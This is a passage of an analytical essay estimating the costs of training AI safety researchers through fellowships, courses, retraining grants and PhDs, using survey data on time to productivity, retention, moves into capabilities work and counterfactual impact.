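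The survey may still help employers decide whom to recruit. Compared with leaving a post empty, the leaders valued a senior hire about five times as much as a junior one, while the top of MATS's residency pay is less than twice the bottom. If the leaders are even roughly right, senior people are a bargain at current nonprofit pay, which would explain why employers find so few of them.

### A senior engineer who retrains for six months

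Suppose an engineer earning $240,000 a year leaves her job to retrain for six months. A donor gives her $26,500 to live on and $48,000 for compute, or $74,500 in all. She would have earned $120,000 at her job, so even with the living money she loses $93,500, ignoring tax. If a nonprofit then hires her, it spends $24,000 on senior staff time and $25,000 on relocation. If nobody hires her, she spends three more months finding an ordinary job and loses another $60,000.

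Including the people who don't find a post, the costs per researcher are:

| Share who find a research post | Donors and employer, per researcher | Engineers, per researcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $123,500 | $93,500 | $217,000 |
| Half | $198,000 | $247,000 | $445,000 |
| A quarter | $347,000 | $554,000 | $901,000 |

If the success rate is 50% or lower, the engineers bear more of the cost than the donors do. The donors' $198,000 comes to about $66,000 for each of the 2.98 productive years in the hypothetical program, on top of the researcher's salary.

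Whether she recovers the $93,500 she lost depends on who hires her. At a nonprofit paying $220,000 a year, she would earn $20,000 less than before and never recover it. At Anthropic, she would earn at least $110,000 more than before and recover it within a year.

A nonprofit could instead hire her first and retrain her on full pay. Six months' salary at $220,000 a year is $110,000, and compute, relocation and staff time bring the total to $207,000. She gives up only $10,000 during the training. If everyone hired this way succeeds, grants are cheaper for donors only when more than 47% of recipients find posts. If a fifth of the salaried trainees fail, the threshold falls to roughly a third.

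### Is advice to change career in mid-life miscalibrated?

Some critics argue that advice organizations encourage too many people like this engineer to try. The advice can be sincere, and taking it can be rational, even though most attempts fail. Suppose she values a research post at $500,000 more than her old job, counting both money and the good she expects to do. The attempt is then worthwhile for her if her chance of success is above about 27%.

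The critics' main point concerns what her attempt adds to the field. If someone else would have filled the post, she adds only the difference between them. Suppose 100 people are competing for ten posts, and the average applicant's work would be worth $600,000 over the whole job. If ability follows an exponential distribution, in which the best people are good but not wildly better than the rest, then one more applicant adds on average

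$$\frac{k\mu}{n+1} = \frac{10 \times \$600{,}000}{101} \approx \$59{,}000$$

where *k* is the number of posts, *μ* the average value and *n* the number of existing applicants. That is about half of the $120,000 in pay that a six-month attempt gives up. The employers get slightly better hires, the advice organization may count a placement, and the roughly 90 people who fail appear in nobody's budget.

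The result depends heavily on how much the best candidates differ from the others. If candidates' value follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, in which a few people are worth many times the average, the same extra applicant adds about $183,000. This is more than the lost pay, but a 90% chance of three further months without work raises the expected loss to $174,000, which nearly cancels the gain. Both calculations assume that employers can tell who is best. If they often can't, the extra applicant adds less.

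People also disagree about whose losses to count. A donor who cares only about safety research might ignore the engineer's lost pay and count only the donations she stops making. If she gave 10% of her income to AI safety, that would be $12,000 over six months, and the attempt would look worthwhile to the donor with either distribution. The engineer has good reason to count her lost pay, so she shouldn't treat general encouragement as evidence about her own chances.

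80,000 Hours says that the few applicants who have what employers want tend to receive several offers, and that organizations may fail to fill a position at all, especially a senior one. This is a reason to expect more from each new applicant, since someone who fills a post that would have stayed empty adds the full value of the work. The argument holds for people who meet the employers' standard but not for those who fall just short, who may learn this only after they have resigned from their previous jobs.

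80,000 Hours' *Recap* put the chance that any single application to an effective altruism organization would succeed below 10%, and sometimes well below. It advised people to apply for other kinds of jobs too, and to prepare in ways that would also help them elsewhere. An engineer who spends six months on machine learning may keep some of the benefit in her next job, so the $93,500 may overstate what she loses if she fails.

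Better still, she can test her chances before resigning. She could study on evenings or weekends without losing salary, and send a few applications to see whether she gets interviews. She could also apply for a transition grant and treat a refusal as a warning. Some of MATS's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which they thought would let employers assess four to five times as many candidates as the current fellowships allow. Taking four weeks off would cost her about $18,000 in pay, or less if she used paid leave.

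These replies don't show whether the current number of attempts is too high. Answering that would require success rates for people at different levels of experience, and estimates of how much the best hires differ from the rest. Employers could provide the success rates by publishing how many people applied, were interviewed and received an offer for each senior post.

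## How long does a new researcher take to become productive?

Someone who can already program can learn to run alignment experiments in about two or three months of full-time study. With a mentor, they can often complete a paper within a year. Learning to choose a good project and lead it seems to take years, though the evidence for that is mostly the opinions of employers and mentors.

Estimates of how long a new researcher takes to become productive differ partly because people have different milestones in mind. A supervised paper isn't enough to make someone productive, but they don't have to lead projects either, since many useful researchers work on questions that somebody else chose.

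### Running experiments

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025) recommends spending at most a month on the basics, such as coding a small language model from scratch. He then suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. On that schedule, a learner starts a more ambitious project after six to eight weeks.

This is advice, and Nanda doesn't measure how long people take. He assumes the reader knows basic Python and machine learning. He also considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little compute and gives quick results. Other kinds of alignment research may take longer to learn.

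ARENA's surveys suggest a similar timescale. Participants in ARENA 6.0 estimated that learning its four weeks of material on their own would have taken about 10.8 weeks: 2.5 for the basics of neural networks, 3.5 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 for evaluations. Participants in ARENA 5.0, 7.0 and 8.0 gave totals of 9.3, 9.4 and 9.6 weeks.

If the 10.8-week figure is right, the course saved each participant 6.8 weeks, worth about $26,000 at the illustrative salary of $200,000. ARENA costs about $12,300 per participant, so the time saved would cover the cost if about half of the participants became productive researchers.

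However, these estimates are weak evidence. Nobody in the survey had tried learning the material alone, and they answered on the last day of a course they had enjoyed, which may have made them generous to the course. But people also often underestimate how long their own projects will take. TARA's participants thought they probably wouldn't have finished alone, so for many people the alternative to a course may be not learning the material at all.

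The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. ARENA 6.0 participants rated their grasp of neural networks at an average of 6.8 out of 10 before the course and 8.0 afterwards. In ARENA 7.0, the average rose from 6.2 to 8.7. The later group apparently learned more, yet thought the same topic would have taken them only 1.6 weeks alone, compared with 2.5 for the earlier group. When ARENA 7.0 asked participants how accurate their starting ratings had been, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right.

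Employers give a longer estimate for people from outside the field. In 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and other experts, and concluded that even people hired for their ability to run experiments quickly can need six months or more of further training if they come from the general job market.

### Completing a supervised paper

Over 80% of the fellows in Anthropic's early cohorts produced papers, though some of them had six months instead of the current four. Submitted papers count toward this figure, so the share of fellows whose papers passed peer review may be lower.

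MATS fellows appear to take longer to publish. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS data from 2026, counts the fellows in each cohort with at least one tracked publication after the program. It lists people under the last cohort they attended, and cohorts 6.1, 7.1 and 8.1 appear to be extensions of the main programs. The table's dates for cohorts 7 and 8 are inferred from MATS's schedule.

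| MATS cohort | Time to publish | Left after the main program | Stayed for an extension | Share with a publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 2 years | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7 | about 18 months | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8 | about 1 year | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9 | about 6 months | 12 of 87 | not listed | 14% |

If the cohorts are comparable, most fellows publish between six and eighteen months after the program. Those who stayed longer published more often in every cohort, but they had more funded time and MATS had selected them for the extension. The papers may also not be the fellows' first. Among recent applicants, a strong publication record before MATS was the best predictor of publishing afterwards.

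Fellows report publishing sooner than the tracker shows. In MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 22 of the 30 respondents from cohort 7 had published about half a year after their program, though only nine had a paper at a top conference. The tracker shows publications for only 14% of cohort 9 at a similar point. Successful alumni are more likely to answer a survey, and some respondents may count work that the tracker omits.

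In an earlier survey, from 2024, 10% of MATS alumni said that the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. If the first group gained nine months on average and the second three and a half (both guesses), the average gain across all alumni was about six weeks. This estimate excludes papers that would never have existed without MATS. Like ARENA's figures, it depends on people's guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

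For PhD students there are only isolated examples, such as the Buterin fellows' 2023 survey paper.

### Why a supervised paper doesn't show independence

A mentor can do the hardest parts of a paper without writing any of it. Suppose two fellows each spend three months on the same question, which their mentor proposed. One notices in the second week that the planned comparison is meaningless and designs a better one. The other runs the original experiment until the mentor spots the problem at a weekly meeting and explains how to fix it. Each ends up as first author of what is effectively the same paper. An employer couldn't tell from the papers which fellow could have done the work without the mentor.

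The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who work well only under close supervision. They wanted mentors to give each fellow a structured evaluation covering independence, speed, communication and research taste, which is the ability to recognize promising questions and drop poor ones. Mentors in MATS's winter 2023–24 program made a similar distinction, judging far more fellows capable of producing a top conference paper than of getting a safety job.

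Publications affect whether someone gets the chance to become productive. At the end of that program, over 60% of MATS scholars said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment. A fellow may therefore need a second supervised paper to get hired, even if they can already work alone.

### Choosing and leading a project

Research taste develops slowly because feedback is slow. Nanda suggests that beginners exploring a model aim to make a new plot every few minutes, so they can learn from hundreds of small mistakes in a month. By contrast, someone who runs three-month projects finds out only four times a year whether they chose a good question. Nanda's short projects give faster feedback, and a mentor can shorten the wait further by pointing out a bad idea before the learner spends three months on it. Nanda also warns that novices often become confident in a research direction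 well before they can recognize a bad one.

In its 2024 report, MATS wrote that in most cases it takes years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully to AI safety. Its research phase lasted only ten weeks, so it preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". MATS expected researchers who create new research directions to take particularly long, because they have to learn many competing theories and test their own in repeated arguments with other researchers. It was more optimistic about people who carry out experiments, since even inexperienced ones can help a team with plenty of work to hand out. Only some of them later lead teams.

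Asya Bergal, who funds training at Coefficient Giving, gives a much shorter estimate. She says that in many cases people, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year. Bergal has seen many such careers, but her job brings her into contact with the successes, and "many cases" could mean well under half. She also seems to count policy work and running programs as useful work.

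Much of the remaining disagreement comes from when people start counting. Bergal describes the career of Marius Hobbhahn, who was handed a book on the dangers of advanced AI in his first week of university, in 2015. He began safety research on the side in 2022, attended MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. He was leading an organization within about a year or two of starting safety research, but he had spent much of the previous seven years studying computer science and machine learning to prepare for that work. A PhD graduate who joins a fellowship can likewise become productive in months because a university has already paid for years of training.

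### How delay and horizon change the cost

The research-year formula shows how many productive years a funder can expect from a placed researcher. With attrition of 10% a year, it gives:

| Time to productivity | Productive years, five-year horizon | Productive years, ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 1 year | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 years | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 years | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 years | 0 | 2.4 |

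A researcher who takes two years to become productive instead of one loses about 0.86 productive years, whatever the horizon. That is 29% of the total over five years but only 16% over ten, so a funder who expects a shorter horizon should pay more to make researchers productive sooner.

Combining these delays with the earlier costs gives a rough comparison of routes. The delays are guesses based on the evidence above, and none of the costs are adjusted for people who would have entered the field anyway.

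| Route and assumed delay | Cost per researcher | Cost per productive year, five-year horizon | Cost per productive year, ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced hire, 3 months | $50,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| MATS fellow, 1 year | $98,000 | $33,000 | $18,000 |
| Retrained engineer (half find posts), 1 year | $198,000 | $66,000 | $37,000 |
| PhD student, productive after 3 years | $615,000 | $308,000 | $104,000 |
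| PhD student, productive at graduation | $615,000 | no productive years | $156,000 |

In the PhD rows, attrition applies only after graduation, because the $615,000 already allows for students who leave earlier. That figure also covers five years of living costs, but the $98,000 for a MATS fellow excludes their salary between the end of the fellowship and the end of the first year. Adding $150,000 for those nine months raises the fellow's cost per productive year to $83,000 over five years and $46,000 over ten.

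A five-year horizon favors hiring experienced people and running fellowships for people who are nearly ready. A short course can still be worth funding if its participants move quickly into research. A new PhD place is worth little unless the student does valuable research before graduating. Persuading a third- or fourth-year PhD student to switch to alignment would make more sense.

Over ten years, a PhD is a reasonable choice if it produces much better researchers. For a researcher who takes five years to become productive to match one who takes one year, each of the slower researcher's productive years must be worth 2.25 times as much. Over 20 years, the required ratio is 1.6. These ratios compare output per researcher, so the PhD would need a larger advantage to make up for its higher cost. A funder who thinks five-year and ten-year horizons are equally likely should expect about 3.5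 times as many productive years from the faster researcher.

How quickly new researchers become productive may matter less if AI systems take over the work they learn first. MATS found that organizations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with research taste and judgment. One reader of Bergal's argument guessed that half of those starting out in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that newcomers would use the same systems to learn faster.

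If running other people's experiments loses its value after three years, a researcher who is ready after one year but never learns to lead projects supplies only 1.6 productive years, even with a ten-year horizon. A researcher who takes five years but can lead projects supplies 2.4.

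## How many stay, and how much does leaving add to the cost?

Roughly 80% of alumni of the larger AI safety fellowships still seem to work in the field a year or two later. This figure includes jobs outside research and comes mostly from programs' own counts and surveys that many alumni didn't answer. Nobody appears to have published an annual departure rate for alignment researchers. If 10% leave each year, departures add about a third to the training cost per productive year, measured over five years.

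### What the alumni surveys found

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, about 157 people. Of the 72 who answered (46%), 56 (78%) said they were working on alignment. That 78% is made up of the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment or control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned) and the 29% who were doing alignment research independently, according to a comment on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

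The 85 people who didn't answer could change the result a lot.

| Assumption about the 85 who didn't answer | Share of all alumni working on alignment |
|---|---|
| None worked on alignment | 36% |
| They did so at half the respondents' rate | 57% |
| They did so at the respondents' rate | 78% |
| All worked on alignment | 90% |

Neither extreme is plausible. The true share was probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, though busy researchers ignore surveys too.

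These answers are two years old and come from people who attended much smaller programs. MATS is working on an updated analysis. MATS's later figure of 80% covers AI safety as a whole, so it doesn't show that retention in alignment has held steady.

MATS followed up a smaller group more closely, the 36 scholars who stayed on for a four-month extension in spring 2024. Only 18 of them took part in the follow-up. About five months after the extension ended, 11 of the 18 (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work and three (17%) had no job. Depending on what the other 18 were doing, the share of the whole group in full-time safety work could be anywhere from 31% to 81%, and the share without a job from 8% to 58%.

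The people who stayed often lacked secure jobs. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, which usually lasts only as long as the grants that fund it. In the larger 2024 survey, 21 of the 56 people working on alignment were independent.

The total cost of a fellow who did an extension was about $130,000 at 2025 prices. If the scholars who didn't reply resembled those who did, that comes to $156,000 for each one still doing at least some safety work and $213,000 for each one doing it full time.

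MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, but it is less useful than that number suggests. The analysis of the answers is unsigned, though MATS's staff or someone working for them probably wrote it, since it is part of a review of how MATS chose its tenth cohort and gives advice for the eleventh. In its table of 106 respondents, the share at an AI safety organization ranges from 83% to 100% by cohort and is about 95% overall, but the written summary gives a range of 50% to "80%+".

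The table is probably wrong. It also puts about 81% of respondents at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, so at least three-quarters of respondents would have to work at both a frontier lab and a safety organization. Some may have counted a lab's safety team as a safety organization, but 81% is far too high for MATS alumni, many of whom work at nonprofits or universities. Someone may have miscoded the answers.

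The summary isn't reliable either. Alumni most often credited MATS with better research or technical skill (32 mentions), ahead of a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24), but the summary says they credited connections and credentials more often than skills.

Even if the coding is right, about a third of the 106 respondents answered too early to provide evidence of retention. They belonged to the eighth cohort, which seems to have run in summer 2025, and were either still at MATS or had only just left.

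In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided the problem of non-response by looking up the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and several policy programs. About 80% were still in AI safety. Clay calls this result preliminary. He worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. His sample also includes people who were still in a fellowship. The result matches MATS's own figure of 80%, which is mildly reassuring, but a third of the sample were MATS fellows, so the two figures partly describe the same people.

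### Kinds of leaving

Some people leave because they can't find a job. MATS found that its unemployed alumni tended to lack a backup plan, technical skill or research experience, or to have trouble moving from a supervised program to an industry job. Most of the extension scholars had hoped for a job at a frontier lab. MATS could not identify a clear case of someone who planned to join one and succeeded, though one person took a technical job outside safety at a lab. These results date from December 2024. Anthropic has hired over 35% of its own fellows, which suggests that prospects may have improved since then.

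Critics had already warned that programs were training more people than the field could employ. In 2023, MATS replied that its alumni were founding teams and organizations that would hire others, and that new employers and funders would enter the field. Both have happened to some extent, but people whose stipends are ending need work before future organizations can hire them.

Others put off the job search by taking another fellowship. About 11% of the people in Clay's data did this, and the share was 20% for ERA and 7% for MATS. These people haven't left, but they haven't found a research post either. A second fellowship at MATS's average price adds $59,000 to the cost of training each of them.

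A second group goes back to a university or an ordinary technology job. In 2023 MATS counted this as a success if the person did more alignment-relevant work there or gained skills that would later get them an alignment job. Kidd thinks many rejected applicants would also do best to start a computer science PhD or work at a regular technology company.

Whether such people are a loss depends on whether they come back. Suppose a researcher becomes productive after one year, leaves at the end of the second and returns at the end of the fourth. Over five years, she works two of a possible four productive years, and over ten years, seven of nine. A headcount would record her as lost in the third year and retained in the fifth.

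Moving into policy, management or grantmaking also reduces the number of alignment researchers, but a funder might welcome it. Bergal encourages such moves. She thinks many of the latest hires at places like Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead organizations that recruit and train people, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her he didn't know how many had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it. Kidd, who went from doing research at MATS to running it, strictly counts as a lost researcher, but hundreds of people have since gone through the program.

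The research-year formula gives a rough idea of when such a move makes up for the lost research. Suppose a researcher leaves two years into a five-year horizon, with attrition of 10% a year. If she had stayed, her expected contribution would have been another 2.6 productive years. Someone who starts training on the day she leaves and takes a year to become productive supplies about 1.6 years before the horizon. She therefore replaces her lost research if she quickly brings in two people of similar ability who would not otherwise have come. Someone who runs a successful program can easily do this, but many managers and policy staff never bring anyone in, so their work has to be justified in other ways.

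### Trainees who join capabilities teams

The most serious departure is a move to capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. If enough trainees do this, a safety program could speed up development of the technology its donors are worried about.

Estimates of how many go into capabilities work vary widely. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) reported doing capabilities work, but other alumni doing such work might have preferred not to answer. Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5% of his sample, worked at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety, though some of them may not be researchers. A commenter on Bergal's article, apparently from MATS, says the program's longer-run career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80% work in safety, that ratio implies that 10% work in capabilities.

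The usual defense is that the safety field is much smaller, so each new person there makes more of a difference. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considers this a clear improvement, even though half of the trainees went into capabilities.

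It isn't obvious why the ratio should matter more than the absolute speed of progress, but a simple model provides a reason. Let *C* be the number of capabilities researchers and *S* the number of safety researchers. If progress is proportional to *C*, the time left before dangerous systems arrive is proportional to 1/*C*. The amount of safety research people can do by then is proportional to *S*/*C*. A program that adds *x* capabilities researchers and *y* safety researchers therefore increases the total as long as

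$$\frac{x}{y} < \frac{C}{S}$$

With the commenter's numbers, a program helps if it sends fewer than ten people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety. If dangerous systems were originally ten years away, the 500 extra capabilities researchers would bring them almost six months closer. Safety researchers would still do about 14,300 years of work before those systems arrived, compared with 10,000 without the program.

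The actual safety field is larger than in this example. Kidd estimates that it has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time people, including staff who do no research. With 3,000 safety researchers and the same 10,000 in capabilities, the limit falls to about 3.3. Even the least favorable estimate for MATS, one person in capabilities for every eight in safety, is far below that.

The model assumes that trainees are typical of whichever field they join, and that progress depends on headcount. If progress depends mainly on computing power, extra capabilities researchers do less harm than the model implies. The model also leaves out what trainees would have done otherwise. In 2023 MATS argued that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since the median scholar was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS also kept its grants well below industry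 internship pay and advertised mainly through AI safety groups, to discourage people who only wanted a start in AI.

MATS went further and estimated in 2023 that one additional safety scholar was worth 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers, partly because it thought most of the latter worked on things like image generation that had little to do with the risks. The more recent comment that gave the eight-to-one ratio raised this to about 100, while calling 10 reasonable. These are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but the cost per researcher is not very sensitive to them. At $59,000 per fellow, with 80% of fellows going into safety and 10% into capabilities, the costs are:

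| Safety researchers needed to offset one capabilities researcher | Net safety researchers per 100 fellows | Cost per net researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.9 | $74,000 |
| 0.1 | 79 | $75,000 |
| 1 | 70 | $84,000 |
| 4 | 40 | $148,000 |
| 8 | 0 | no finite cost |

The cost would not change much unless a typical capabilities researcher does several times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

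One commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in the risks of AI, and that if we count those companies among the results, the efforts have probably done more harm than good. Another replied that anyone who blames these efforts for the companies must also credit them with the public understanding of the risks. Bergal found this reply convincing. She added that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that a training program can hardly speed it up. She is probably right about ordinary graduates who join large companies, but her argument is weaker for the rare ones who found a new lab or make a major discovery.

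Another objection is that researchers could speed up AI progress even if they stay in safety. Some alignment research makes current models more reliable, and so more useful and easier to sell, but its methods may fail on systems much more capable than people. Counting how many alumni work in each field can't settle this objection, because the count doesn't measure the value of their research.

### What attrition does to the cost

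The table applies the research-year formula to a MATS fellow who costs $98,000 per placed researcher and becomes productive after a year.

| Yearly attrition | Productive years, five-year horizon | Cost per productive year | Productive years, ten-year horizon | Cost per productive year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | $25,000 | 9.0 | $11,000 |
| 5% | 3.4 | $28,000 | 6.9 | $14,000 |
| 10% | 3.0 | $33,000 | 5.4 | $18,000 |
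| 20% | 2.3 | $43,000 | 3.4 | $29,000 |

When attrition rises from 5% to 20%, the cost of a productive year increases by about half over a five-year horizon and doubles over a ten-year one. So attrition, unlike slow training, matters most to funders with long horizons.

The effect of attrition looks smaller once salary is included. Over five years, with a salary of $200,000 a year, a productive year costs $233,000 with 10% attrition and $243,000 with 20%, a difference of 4%. An employer stops paying a researcher who leaves, so only the training money is lost. But the formula treats every productive year as equally valuable. If researchers learn to lead projects only after several years, those who leave in their fourth year go before doing their best work, and the loss is larger than the formula shows.

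It is hard to say which row of the table is right, because the 80% of MATS alumni still in AI safety is a single count that doesn't separate those who never found a place in the field from those who left later. Only the later departures belong in the attrition rate, since the $98,000 already allows for fellows who never found a place. Suppose the alumni had finished the program two years earlier on average. If everyone found a place at first, attrition has been about 11% a year. If a tenth never found one, it has been about 6%, and if a fifth never did, nobody has left since.

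Measuring how many people stay requires following the same people for several years. MATS evidently has some data like this, since its eight-to-one ratio came from such data, but it doesn't seem to have published the share who remain one, two and three years after each program. Clay shares his data with researchers on request, and checking on the same 647 people again would give a first estimate. Coefficient Giving's surveys from 2020 and 2023 can't provide one, because they mainly covered people who were working in the field or likely to do so, and missed most of those who had left. Kidd has written that producing a researcher involves a "high drop-out rate", but gave no number. Figures on PhD completion are a poor substitute because they are old and cover students in every subject.

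Preventing a departure may be cheaper than training a replacement. At the average rate for study grants, a six-month grant for a trained researcher between jobs would cost $26,500. If one recipient in three stays in the field because of the grant, each researcher kept costs about $80,000. That is less than the $98,000 cost of a new researcher from MATS, who would also need a year to become productive. But if only one in ten stays because of the grant, and the rest would have found a job anyway or will leave despite it, each researcher kept costs $265,000.

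## How much of the result would have happened anyway, and why do estimates disagree?

No AI safety training program appears to have published a measurement of its additional share, the fraction of placed researchers who would not have entered the field without it. Existing estimates rely on participants' opinions or assumed percentages. Plausible values run from under 10% to nearly 80%. For MATS, varying the share alone across that range changes the cost of an additional placement from over $800,000 to about $95,000.

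### Why selective programs look effective

Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants. The best 100 each have a 60% chance of ending up in safety research whether or not they are admitted, and the other 900 have a 20% chance. The fellowship admits the best 100, pays them for three months and teaches them nothing. It can truthfully report a 60% placement rate, three times the rate among the people it rejected, although it caused none of those placements.

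Real programs presumably teach something, but selection can still account for most of the gap. Some of the best evidence comes from biomedical research. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) studied people who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. Of the winners, 19.2% later received an R01, the agency's most prestigious grant for independent researchers, compared with 8.8% of the unsuccessful applicants. Comparing winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar review scores and backgrounds shrank the gap from 10.4 percentage points to between 2.6 and 4.6. Stricter matching gave estimates ranging from 1.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero, to 5.1.

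A two-year fellowship cost about $120,000 at 2018 prices. Since 19.2% of fellows later received an R01, that is $625,000 per recipient. Using the matched effect instead, the cost is $2.6 million to $4.6 million per additional recipient, meaning a fellow who would not otherwise have received an R01. The extra cost to the government was lower, because other grants paid some of the unsuccessful applicants to work as postdocs. In the narrower sample used for matching, 20.4% of winners received an R01, and roughly 13% to 23% of those recipients would not have received one without the fellowship.

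*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian grants to young medical scientists had no detectable effect on their publications or citations, an even weaker result. Pooling the Russian data with studies from four other countries produced a small effect, but the author attributes it to scientists who already published often before they applied.

### Asking participants

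The easiest way to estimate the share of the result that would not have happened anyway is to ask people what changed their careers. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey covered 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and training organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents were asked to name the four most important influences on their current path, without a list to choose from. According to Asya Bergal, 60% named at least one program or organization that her team was funding.

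| Influence | Share naming it in their top four | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| Redwood's MLAB and REMIX bootcamps | 2% | 7 |
| SERI MATS, as MATS was then called | 2% | 6 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 2% | 5 |

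The 2% is a poor measure of how well MATS worked, because few respondents can have attended it. MATS was small in 2023, and its first four programs had only about 157 participants. If 12 respondents attended (a hypothetical number), half of them named MATS as a top influence. University groups probably lead the table partly because so many people have belonged to one.

The survey focused on people already in the field. This matters less here than for measuring retention, because the additional share concerns only people who were placed. But the sample also included people in policy, biosecurity and grantmaking, whose careers may depend on different influences from those of alignment researchers.

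The larger problem is that someone can truthfully name 80,000 Hours among their top four influences and still might have entered the field without it, so the 60% is not the share who would otherwise have stayed out. The figure also counts organizations that the team was funding by 2023, which may have influenced some respondents before the team funded them. Respondents who hoped for a grant also had a reason to overstate the influence of the funder's programs, though an open question makes this less likely than a checklist would.

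Asking participants what would have happened without the program helps, but the wording matters. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. If we guess that "possibly" means a 30% chance, that "probably" means 75%, and that the answers split evenly between them, then only about 41% of the publications would not have happened otherwise. Even careful respondents can't check their answers, because they never saw how their careers would have gone without the program.

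### Assuming a percentage

80,000 Hours assumed, without measurements, that BlueDot's courses made people 10% more likely to join the field. The table applies shares from several sources to MATS's average of $74,000 per placement.

| Source of the share | Additional share | Cost per additional placement |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni answering "possibly" or "probably" | 78% | $95,000 |
| The same answers, weighted by the guesses above | 41% | $180,000 |
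| Matched applicants for NIH fellowships | 13% to 23% | $320,000 to $570,000 |
| 80,000 Hours' assumption for BlueDot | 9% | $810,000 |

None of these shares describes MATS placements. The alumni answered a question about papers, an R01 is much harder to get than a first safety job, and BlueDot's courses are far shorter than a fellowship. But people do borrow figures like these, and the estimates in the table differ by a factor of more than eight even though they use the same budget and placement rate.

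### Several programs and one researcher

Bergal's article describes the career of someone called Adam, who knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. At college he joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team. He met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood at one of its retreats and applied to MATS, and he did the program at Redwood. He enjoyed it so much that he took time off from college, and he has worked at Redwood since.

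If Adam needed the reading group, the retreat and MATS to become a researcher, each can correctly count him as an additional researcher, but adding their counts together would count him three times.

The programs' additional shares can also add up to less than their combined effect. If either the retreat or MATS would have been enough to bring Adam into the field, closing one would change nothing, so each has an additional share of zero, even though closing both would keep him out. Adam also became more worried as language models improved, so he might have entered the field without any of these programs.

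The Shapley value, a standard tool in economics, splits credit among programs so that the shares sum to the total. It adds the programs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average of what it adds. If all three are necessary, only the last one added makes a difference. Each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets credit for a third of a researcher. If either of two programs is enough, each gets half. This gives a sensible total cost, but a funder who wants to close one program still needs to know what would happen if only that program disappeared.

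### Comparing admitted applicants with near misses

Rejected applicants provide direct evidence of what happens without a program. Most of them were weaker than those admitted, so the fairest comparison is between applicants who just missed the cutoff and those who just made it. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. If ability changes smoothly with an applicant's score but the admission rate jumps at the cutoff, a jump in later outcomes at the same score probably comes from admission.

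*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) used this method to study junior scientists who applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005. It compared 561 applicants who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly lost. The groups did not differ detectably on 11 characteristics, including past publications, citations and the reputation of their institutions. Narrowly losing led to an additional 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years.

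But the near misses who stayed did better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues tested whether this was only because weaker near misses had dropped out. They removed enough of the least successful winners to equalize the dropout rates, and the near misses still did better.

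The two groups published about the same number of papers per person. So if nearly all the winners stayed, the near misses as a group produced about as many highly cited papers as the winners, despite losing more people. A funder who counted the people who stayed would conclude that the grants worked, while one who counted highly cited papers might see no benefit.

Winning a grant affects later funding more clearly than it affects research output. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, one threshold study found that narrow winners collected more than twice as much later funding as near misses, partly because the losers stopped competing. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) matched winners and losers of British medical awards. Winners raised more money afterwards but overall had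 no more papers or citations, though the women who won were cited more than the women who lost. The study excluded 45 losers who had won an early-career award from another funder. Excluding them probably makes the awards look more useful than they were, because it leaves out losers who found funding elsewhere.

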